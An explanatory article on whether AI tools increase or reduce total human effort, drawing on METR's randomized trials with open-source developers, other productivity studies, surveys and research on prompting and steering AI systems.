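# When AI tools increase rather than reduce total human effort

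## What counts as human effort in a finished product

AI tools can shorten the visible part of a job while increasing the total human work that goes into the finished product. Generative AI can produce a first version of a text, image, video or program within minutes, but people still have to tell it what they want, choose among its outputs, check them and fix mistakes. This can take more hours of work than doing the job by hand. One example, if its makers are right, is the 45-second Christmas advertisement that McDonald's released in the Netherlands in December 2025 and, according to The Star's *McDonald's pulls AI Christmas ad after backlash* (2025), withdrew three days later. Melanie Bridge, head of the company that made it from AI-generated clips, wrote that the hours "far exceeded a traditional shoot", and BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes her figure of ten people working full-time for five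 weeks.

Emlyn Davies, of the production company Bomper Studio, answered that ten people is a tiny number compared with a live-action shoot, and asked about the actors and the choir who would have been in it. Neither of them estimated the hours a live-action version would have taken, so the dispute can't be settled, but it shows how much the total depends on who is counted. Human effort means the total hours worked by everyone involved until the person who ordered the product accepts it. That includes the actors' hours and those of a colleague who has to correct a mistake after the team has handed the work over.

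### Hours, calendar time, money and strain

Accounts of AI at work often report something other than hours of human effort, such as calendar time, which is how long the customer waits. Ten people working for five weeks put in fifty person-weeks of labour, and twenty people might put in the same labour in half the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of teams that use AI. Under the model's assumptions, calendar time can grow as slowly as the square root of a project's size, while human effort grows in direct proportion to it. A project four times as large could then take only twice as many weeks but would take four times as many hours of human effort.

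Money is also a poor measure of human effort. Blom (2026), in *De nieuwe tv-commercial van Matt Sleeps bestaat volledig uit AI-beelden*, reported that the Dutch mattress company Matt Sleeps went from idea to finished AI commercial in two weeks, on a fraction of the usual budget. Neither figure shows how many people worked on it, or for how long each day. A production without a film crew, locations or travel can cost far less and still keep a few specialists working for longer. Bridge (2025), in *How The Gardening.club made AI Christmas Magic for McDonald's NL latest campaign*, makes roughly this claim about the McDonald's film, whose scenes would have needed a "monstrous budget" in live action.

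Bridge also wrote that the team "hardly slept" for seven weeks, which is closer to a statement about strain, meaning how hard the work feels. Strain and hours can change independently. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to do short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist, either alone or with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale of mental effort, the average rating was 2.36 for those working alone and 1.74 for those with the chatbot. The tasks took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a difference that chance could explain. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot users were ten seconds slower. A separate group of participants had predicted that AI would save almost a minute. Workers can correctly feel that AI made a task easier while wrongly believing that it saved time, so their impressions cannot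 replace measured time.

### Three claims that sound alike

"AI created more work" can mean that a fixed piece of work took longer with AI than without it. To show a slowdown in this strict sense, researchers have to define the task before anyone knows whether AI will help with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) did this with programmers who maintain large public software projects.

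The claim that AI increases effort can also mean that the same kind of product now takes more hours. Bridge means it this way when she compares an AI advertisement with a filmed one. But she says the agency wrote the script for AI because its scale was out of reach for a live-action crew, so the two would not have been the same film, and some of the extra hours may have gone into a more ambitious product.

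Total human effort can also rise because people produce more, even when each item takes less time. If a team's time per report falls from ten hours to six, but it writes twenty reports a month instead of ten, its monthly hours rise from 100 to 120.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Becker and colleagues point out that several earlier studies of AI coding tools counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found increases of 14 to 51 per cent. Such counts can rise with no change in the work behind a given feature, because the code is wordier or programmers split their work into smaller pieces. In their own trial, programmers wrote 47 per cent more code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when they could use AI. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the line count alone doesn't show whether the programmers did more than the task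 required or did the same work in wordier code.

### The accounting

For a piece of work that someone hands to an AI system, the human effort breaks down as follows:

**human effort with AI = steering + waiting + selection + checking + repair + rework by others**

Steering is telling the system what to produce, through prompts, background material, examples and redirection. Selection is generating several outputs and choosing among them. Checking is inspecting an output to see whether it is right, and repair is fixing or redoing a bad output before handing it over. Rework is correction needed after the handover, often done by somebody who never used the AI tool. The total also includes any part of the job that the person still does by hand. It has to be compared with the hours needed to do the whole job without AI, including checking, repair and rework, since people make mistakes without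 AI too.

Waiting is hard to count because it is human effort when a person watches the system run, but not when they do something else useful in the meantime. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it estimated how much time staff members saved by using coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window once if the person typed at least one message in it, however many sessions were running. Adding up the session lengths would have counted the same time more than once when sessions overlapped.

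Liang's model has a similar breakdown, into specification, verification, correction and decomposition (cutting a job into pieces that the system can handle). It has no separate term for the effort of dealing with errors that surface after the handover, which can be large. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI speeds up the first version, but some errors pass human review and come back later as new work. Average time savings per task then overstate what the organisation gains, because some of the work has only been moved to later.

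How far a fast tool can shorten the whole job follows from Amdahl's law: the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made the argument about computers with many processors, and it holds for any work that has a fast part and a slow part. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of the original time by a factor *s*, then

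speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a report takes ten hours, six for drafting and four for finding out what the client wants and checking the result. A tool that drafts ten times faster cuts the six hours to 36 minutes. The report now takes 4.6 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if drafting were instant, the report would still take four hours, which is 2.5 times faster.

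The formula holds only if the four hours stay fixed. With AI they may grow, because a person has to explain to the system what they would otherwise have just done, and closely read a draft they did not write. If that adds six hours, the report takes 10.6 hours instead of 10, even though drafting is ten times faster.

Liang extends the idea by making the slow part the share of decisions that are novel, meaning the system cannot predict what the person wants. In this model, a better system lowers the human hours per unit of work, but a job twice as large still takes twice the human hours. That proportionality comes from the model's assumptions. Once the system can do the whole job alone, human effort drops to almost nothing. Liang calls the lack of a middle ground between these two states the prediction most likely to be wrong, and a system that learned a person's wishes during a job would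 fall between them.

### Comparing two whole workflows

Most published figures on time saved exclude any work done after the worker hands over the product. Lijo objects to this in *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026) and distinguishes two ways of measuring time saved. What Lijo calls the stopwatch view counts only the recorded time saved by one worker. The ledger view compares two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the result.

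Two analysts, for example, are each assigned a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings, which takes 90 minutes to write by hand. Both use the same AI model. One checks the AI draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft without checking it and sends it off after six minutes, with the same two errors still in it. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but whoever relies on the brief will have to find the errors and undo what followed from them. If that takes an hour, the unchecked brief takes 66 minutes of work in total, compared with 34 for the checked one. If it takes more than 84 minutes, writing the brief by hand would have been quicker.

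Lijo turns this into two measures. Both treat the finished products of a whole group of tasks, some done with AI and some without.

- **Time saved** is one minus the ratio of average worker time with AI to average worker time without it. A value of 0.3 means that the assisted workers spent 30 per cent fewer hours, and a negative value is a slowdown.
- **Excess escaped defects** is the share of handed-over products that contain an error when people worked with AI, minus the same share when they worked without it. An escaped defect is an error still in the product at handover. The figure is negative if AI helped people to catch their own mistakes.

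The second measure requires someone to inspect both groups' products without knowing which group made which. An inspector who misses the same proportion of errors in both will understate any difference between the groups, but won't find a difference where none exists.

When AI makes work faster with fewer defects, or slower with more, its effect on total effort is clear. When it makes work faster but with more defects, the time saved has to be weighed against the time spent fixing them. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task to get the break-even repair time per defect. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks reduces total effort only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

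The time AI saves can look like a poor trade once errors are counted. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4, a 2023 model, for a task they had picked because the model handled it badly. Consultants who also received an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without AI, and got the answer right 60 per cent of the time, against 84.5 per cent. By Lijo's calculation, the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo, not much longer than the whole task took without AI. Neither measure captures how much work an error makes for the people who find it later. Researchers would have to observe those people to find out, and few studies do.

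### What a trial can establish

Comparing people who use AI with people who do not can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), workers who used AI for single steps of a task were 24.3 per cent faster than those who used none, while workers who handed over the entire task were 17.7 per cent slower. Part of the extra time went into checking and correcting, but these workers also tended to know less about the task, so the tool is not the only possible cause.

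A randomized trial removes this difficulty by randomly assigning the tool to people or tasks. In Becker and colleagues' trial at METR, 16 programmers listed real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. With 246 tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, but the tasks assigned to AI had somewhat longer forecasts, so the researchers used the forecasts to correct for the difference. After the correction, tasks took 19 per cent longer when programmers could use the AI tools of February to June 2025.

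Chance affects an estimate like this, and researchers express how much with a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Here it runs from a slowdown of about 2 per cent to one of 39 per cent. Lijo recalculated it with a method suited to small numbers of participants and got a range from just below zero to about 42 per cent. A slowdown is still the most likely reading of the data, but its size is very uncertain, and Lijo's range just barely includes no effect.

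The measured effect on human effort also depends on which average is used. If AI lengthens a ten-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80, the average change per task is an increase of 15 per cent, yet total time falls from 110 minutes to 95. Lijo shows that the METR data support a slowdown of 19 per cent for the typical task and 24 per cent for total hours. When human effort is measured as a sum of hours, the change in total hours is the relevant figure.

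Even a well-run randomized trial has limits. No programmer did the same task twice, so the trial can estimate AI's average effect but cannot identify which tasks it helped with. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped with anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of them. Randomization also does not control who agrees to take part. When METR (2026) began a new trial with later tools in August 2025, a growing number of programmers declined because they no longer wanted to work without AI. They were probably among the people AI helps most, so METR believes its new estimate of the speedup is too low.

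## Randomized trials with software developers

The best-known evidence that AI can slow skilled people down comes from a trial that Becker and colleagues ran at METR, using AI tools available from February to June 2025. Earlier trials had found that developers worked faster with AI, but those trials mostly used small exercises that researchers had made up. METR studied experienced developers doing work they had already planned, on projects they knew well.

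### The trial of early 2025

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 changes to it. The average project was ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR found the developers through professional networks, online forums and the code-hosting site GitHub, and paid them $150 an hour.

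Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything much longer than two hours into smaller pieces. After the coin flips, developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 of the tasks. On the other 110, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. Their usual models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic.

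A task ended only when the code was ready to go into the project. Developers typically submitted their change to another contributor, who reviewed it and could ask for corrections. The developers recorded their own working time before and after that review, excluding any days spent waiting for an answer. The measure therefore includes the time they spent steering the AI, checking and repairing its output, and reworking the code. It omits the reviewer's hours, so it slightly understates total human effort.

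To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of that time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI tools and 0 if it did not. *ε* is everything else that affected the time. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not have influenced the forecasts. The proportional change in time is exp(*β*) − 1, and a *β* of about 0.17 gives the slowdown of 19 per cent. This is the effect of being allowed to use AI, and developers used none on about 16 per cent of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

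The researchers still found a slowdown in several checks. Because developers timed themselves, the researchers compared the reported times with the length of the screen recordings. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25 per cent based on the recordings and 24 per cent based on the reports. By the end of the study, 27 tasks had not been reviewed, so the researchers used an average for the time spent after review. Extreme assumptions about that time, in either direction, changed the slowdown to 14 or 23 per cent. When the researchers estimated the effect for each developer separately, three-quarters were slower with AI.

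### What the developers believed

Before the random assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. After the study, in which each worked for some 30 hours, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, paying more for accurate answers, and their predictions were further off. On average, the economists predicted a 39 per cent reduction in time and the machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

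The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, a third or more. But they greatly overestimated the savings across the board.

This over-optimism helps explain how a slowdown was possible. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues also considered whether developers knowingly traded speed for ease, and found mixed evidence. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, another noticed no difference, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the study. Domenic Denicola, a participant who published an account of his work in the trial, found that getting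 an agent to write repetitive tests was more fun than writing them himself, though he did not think it was faster.

### Where the time went

Developers usually recorded their screens. METR had people label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds, in 143 hours of these recordings (29 per cent of all hours worked). After the researchers removed broken recordings, cases of cheating and recordings that did not match the reported times, 74 tasks remained.

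With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent the difference on prompting, waiting for output, checking it, and periods when nothing happened on the screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9 per cent of the time, and waiting took about 4 per cent. For a task that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, that would be roughly 11 minutes of checking and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. These shares are approximate because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers did not record small corrections after a review.

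Much of the checking was spent on code that developers didn't keep, because they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the changes Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the change. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and did the work by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, 56 per cent often had to make major changes, and 75 per cent read every line.

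Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He reported that when he asked the agent for large numbers of tests, it ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as putting a link to the fixed bug at the top of each test. He had to check each result and refine his prompt so that the next attempt would avoid the same mistake. Eventually the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would have to start a new session and paste the prompt back in.

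Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks they could do without looking things up. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of a project, did not see how an agent could do better there.

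Experienced maintainers also know things that no one has written down. One participant gave the example of a line of code that has to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and said this kind of knowledge is very hard to give to the model. The size of the projects also caused problems. Some developers described agents editing unrelated parts of a large file, and the developers then had to find and undo those edits.

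Becker and colleagues list five likely causes: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They call the evidence for these causes speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The evidence was unclear for ten other possible causes and pointed against six more.

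### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen developers. Lijo calculates that the design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 25 per cent or more. To detect a 10 per cent change equally well, METR would have needed about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. The participants were also not a representative sample of the profession. Becker and colleagues included a table of claims that their results do not support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers. METR (2025) wrote the following month that it had thought hard about how to prevent predictable misreadings without distorting the result.

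Other critics said that the developers had too little practice. Although 93 per cent had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, and METR trained them during part of a 30-minute call. If inexperience had caused the slowdown, the slowdown should have shrunk as the study went on. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor.

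The trial offers little evidence about developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The only developer who had reported that much was about 25 per cent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had made a mistake on the form and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and including both brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

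Denicola had hardly used coding agents before the trial, because his employer, Google, bars staff from using most outside AI tools at work. He doubts that inexperience explains much, since he found agent mode easy to learn, and thinks the size of the projects and the poor reliability of the AI matter more. He accepts that developers could get more out of the tools by writing standing instructions for them, but judged that this was not worth the effort for nine tasks over a few weekends. Quentin Anthony, the participant with the largest speedup, was 38 per cent faster with AI. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), he advises people to start new chats often, choose models for their strengths and firmly limit the time they spend with them. Such a limit would have helped the developer who lost an hour to a failed attempt.

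The choice of tasks may have biased the result against AI. Developers wrote their own task lists and knew that AI might be randomly forbidden, so they could leave out work they didn't want to do by hand. One participant said afterwards that this had happened with large, open-ended tasks, where the gain from AI might have been greater. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the submitted tasks were smaller than the developers' normal work. Based on earlier research, they think such well-defined tasks should suit AI, but the tasks also suit experts, so they don't know which way the selection biased the result.

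Paying by the hour gave developers no reason to hurry, but Becker and colleagues feared that a bonus for each finished task would lead them to split up their work or lower their standards. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if developers dawdled more when AI was available, for instance by reading social media while they waited, as one developer admitted to doing. Some developers may also have done more than a task required because AI made the extra work easier. But those who reported doing so were slowed down less than the others, so this is an unlikely cause.

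The age of the tools matters more today than any of these objections. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Denicola worked on one task at a time, and expected the real gains to come from running many agents at once and reviewing their work in turn. The trial could not measure this. Becker and colleagues wrote that later models might speed up the same developers in the same projects.

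### Three slowdowns from one set of data

Lijo's two estimates of the slowdown, 19 per cent for the typical task and 24 per cent for total hours, both adjust for task difficulty. Without that adjustment, the slowdown is 34 per cent. This figure is too high because developers had forecast that the tasks on which they could use AI would take longer even without it, an average of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues had also reported the 34 per cent figure and given the same explanation.

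The gap between 19 and 24 per cent has a different cause. Times varied more when developers could use AI, so more tasks took extremely long. The equation above uses logarithms, which give those tasks less weight than a sum of hours does.

Lijo's range for the share of tasks on which AI helped runs from 3 to 82 per cent, and a small example shows how it can be so wide. Suppose three tasks take 20, 40 and 60 minutes with AI and 10, 30 and 50 minutes without it, but the researchers do not know which times belong to the same task. If the times match up in order, from shortest to longest, AI slowed down all three tasks. But if the tasks that took 20, 40 and 60 minutes with AI would have taken 30, 50 and 10 minutes without it, AI helped on two of the three. Lijo did the same calculation with METR's data, after adjusting each time for the developer's forecast. The average slowdown could come from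 small losses on almost every task, or from large losses on a few and small gains on the rest.

### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results and their reasons for not trusting them. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. Together, the two groups worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time without further instructions.

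The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. Lijo calculates a saving of 25 per cent in total hours for the returning developers but draws no conclusion from it because there were so few people and so much selection.

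METR wrote these results as a "speedup of -18%" and of -4%, where the minus sign means less time. Some readers have taken this notation to mean another slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", but that estimate went from 19 per cent more time to 18 per cent less. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects online posts that said METR had now found an 18 per cent productivity boost, although METR had said that its data were too compromised to give a reliable figure.

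The main problem was the developers' reluctance to work without AI. Some declined to take part because of it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to decline. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

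This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60 per cent of the time on three of them and 5 per cent on the other seven. If the developer submits only those seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5 per cent, but the saving over all ten tasks would be 21.5 per cent. The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will help with. The first trial supports this assumption, since its developers overestimated the savings in general but were right about which tasks AI suited best.

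Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, again hiding part of AI's benefit. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more documentation or tests under one condition than the other, or took on different kinds of tasks because they had agents.

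METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Selection seems to have affected a minority of the developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

### Trials that found time saved

Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. In a trial published in 2023, Peng and colleagues hired freelancers on Upwork to write a basic web server in JavaScript. The group with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types, finished in 56 per cent less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the confidence interval as 21 to 89 per cent, so the size of the effect was uncertain there too. In a 2024 trial inside a company, Paradis and colleagues found that developers were 21 per cent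 faster on a set exercise. Borg (2025) ran a two-part experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Those who added a feature to a web application with the assistants of late 2024 took 30.7 per cent less time at the median, although the researchers treat this comparison as observational.

The largest experiments took place inside companies. Cui and colleagues compared 4,867 developers with and without an AI assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American firm, and found that those with one submitted 26 per cent more code changes. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. That would fit with METR's first trial. But developers can submit more changes without saving any time.

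All of these studies tested assistants that complete code or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) calls them first-generation tools and says productivity research had hardly touched agents. There is now a little more evidence. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarizes a 2025 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI. Twenty experienced Copilot users, all new to agents, worked on some tasks with Copilot and others with an agent called OpenHands. They got 60 per cent of the tasks right with the agent and 25 per cent with Copilot. Among those who solved a task correctly, the agent roughly halved the time they actively spent on it.

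METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the most recent trial, a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so there was no group without it for developers to avoid, but the pilot therefore cannot show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand. It also tested only one task, and the results were easy to check because the program's running time gave a clear score.

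| Trial | Tools | Work | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, published 2023 | Small program from scratch | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | Company tools, published 2024 | Set exercise | 21% faster |
| Borg | Assistants of late 2024 | New feature in a web application | 30.7% less time (median) |
| Cui and colleagues | Assistants, published 2025 | Everyday work at three firms | 26% more output |
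| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Own tasks in familiar projects | 19% more time |
| METR, follow-up | Agents and assistants, late 2025 | Own tasks | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new); unreliable |
| RDEL | OpenHands against Copilot, 2025 | Set tasks | About half the active time, where correct |
| METR, pilot | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6, 2026 | One research task | 45% less active time for the same result |

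Familiarity with the code is the best-supported explanation for why the trials' results differ. Peng's freelancers started with an empty file, so they had no knowledge of the project that the AI lacked. The company experiments and METR's first trial both suggest that AI helps people less when they know the code well, and METR's developers knew their code better than almost anyone.

The size of the surrounding project also matters, probably more than the length of the task. METR's tasks took about two hours on average, but each change had to fit into a large existing codebase. A basic web server is self-contained and, as Becker and colleagues point out, probably resembles many programs in AI models' training data.

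The standard of quality also differed. Peng's participants had to pass automatic tests, which they could see while they worked. In METR's trial, the code had to satisfy the maintainers of a demanding project, who expect documentation, tests and a consistent style. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task working in some of these projects, but left out documentation or tests, or broke the style rules. A trial that scored only whether the code worked would have counted many of those attempts as finished.

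These conditions and the tools all varied together, so comparing the trials cannot show how much each one contributes. The returning developers in METR's follow-up come closest to a test of the tools alone, because the same people went from losing time to apparently saving it, but selection and lower pay confound that comparison. Evidence other than trials also suggests that coding has become faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output, and with agents the obstacle was code review.

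### What developers say about their own speed

Surveys are a tempting substitute when trials become hard to run. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, conducted between February and April. METR asked how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced. The two can differ because of task substitution, in which people use AI to quickly build things of little value that they would never have built without it. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3, meaning that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

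The respondents also thought that AI was helping them more over time. The median value uplift they reported was 1.3 for March 2025, looking back, and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. In March 2025, the participants in METR's first trial were losing time with AI while believing they were saving it. The survey answer for that month could still be right, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed. But the trial is the only study METR knows of that compared self-reports with field-experiment measurements for the same people and the same work, and the two differed by about 40 percentage points.

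METR checked whether its survey answers were consistent by asking about value in three ways. Two of these should have given matching results but differed noticeably. The answers were still broadly consistent, and METR removed only 3 per cent of respondents for suspicious patterns. Such checks can show that people hold a stable belief about AI, but not that the belief is true.

The respondents may not be typical either. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. It found public work to compare with the claims of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. It doubted two other claims because the descriptions did not fit what it knew about agents.

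METR's own employees reported a smaller value uplift than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, the trial may have made them too pessimistic, or their work may be different. METR weakly favors the first explanation. It advises AI companies that want to track their own progress to ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, rather than asking the employees themselves.

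## Steering: telling the system what is wanted

Some of the time developers lost in METR's 2025 trial went into writing prompts. People who do a job by hand can act on most of what they want without putting it into words. When they give the job to an AI system, they have to explain what they want, and the system fills any gap with a guess.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with a very long layover, which the traveller did not want but had not ruled out. A traveller booking the flight themselves would see the layover and pick another flight, without making a rule about layovers.

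### Why an intention takes time to state

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the difficulty of turning a wish into a request. People have to work out what the system can do, how to word the request, and what output to expect. Much of what they know about a job is also tacit, meaning they use it but cannot easily state it.

Ellis and Huang's experiment tested how well people can put their preferences into words. Between February and April 2026, 267 American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with different prizes and odds. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries, knowing that their bonus might depend on its choices. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the instructions or the 13 earlier choices, and compared its picks with the participants' own choices in 13 new lotteries.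 The picks matched 71 per cent of the time with the instructions and 74 per cent with the earlier choices. Giving the model only two of the earlier choices worked as well as giving it the instructions.

Instructions that an AI wrote in the participants' place worked about as well as the full set of choices. So the information could be put into words, but people struggled to do so. The three-point gap is small, and a quarter of the participants did better with their own instructions. But a preference between lotteries is much simpler than most of what people want from a report or a program.

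Users sometimes cannot tell an AI system exactly what they want because they have not worked it out yet. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that people usually begin a complex task with an abstract goal and make it concrete through sketches and partial attempts. If the system answers the first vague request with a finished essay, the user skips that stage and may have to spend more time on revision. This position paper does not measure the extra revision. Jo and colleagues also tested two existing methods for training models to handle incomplete requests. One often produced polished output too early, and the other tended to ask generic, sometimes unnecessary questions that delayed any help.

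In real programming sessions, much of the steering happens after the first request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions that used Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its output in about 50 per cent. The second figure includes some reports that the code had failed, which belong to repair rather than steering. An AI model classified the messages, so some may be misclassified.

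*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 57 per cent of developers said that they watched their agents work and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65 per cent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. One developer wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

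Not all steering is extra work, because people also plan when they work by hand. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, in sessions of about 40 minutes. The developers' written plans doubled as instructions to the agent, so they thought the job through and explained it in one step. But a plan could not cover everything, and one developer said the agent filled some gaps with guesses that became visible only in the finished work. Developers sometimes fixed small faults themselves because that was faster than writing another prompt.

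### When the request takes longer than the task

Explaining a small enough job takes longer than doing it. Yu and colleagues found where this happened with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a study of short tasks. It covered 12 kinds of task, each in an easier and a harder version, and each of the 1,001 participants did four tasks. Those assigned to the chatbot had to send it at least one message. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took, and the researchers left out wrong and careless answers.

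People with the chatbot spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds reading and using the answer, which together made up practically all of the time a task took them. On the easier versions, this made using the chatbot slower than working without it. A more capable model would hardly have helped there, because the time went into writing the prompt and reading the answer. Participants copied 41 per cent of the prompts straight from the task instructions, which made them much faster, but on the easier versions even copying and pasting took longer than doing the task without the chatbot.

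AI clearly sped up six of the 24 tasks:

- writing a five-sentence product review (89 seconds saved)
- rewriting a long, clumsy text (81 seconds)
- finding five other words for "enjoy" (57 seconds)
- summarizing a 200-word article (37 seconds)
- adding seven numbers (31 seconds)
- summarizing a 50-word article (23 seconds)

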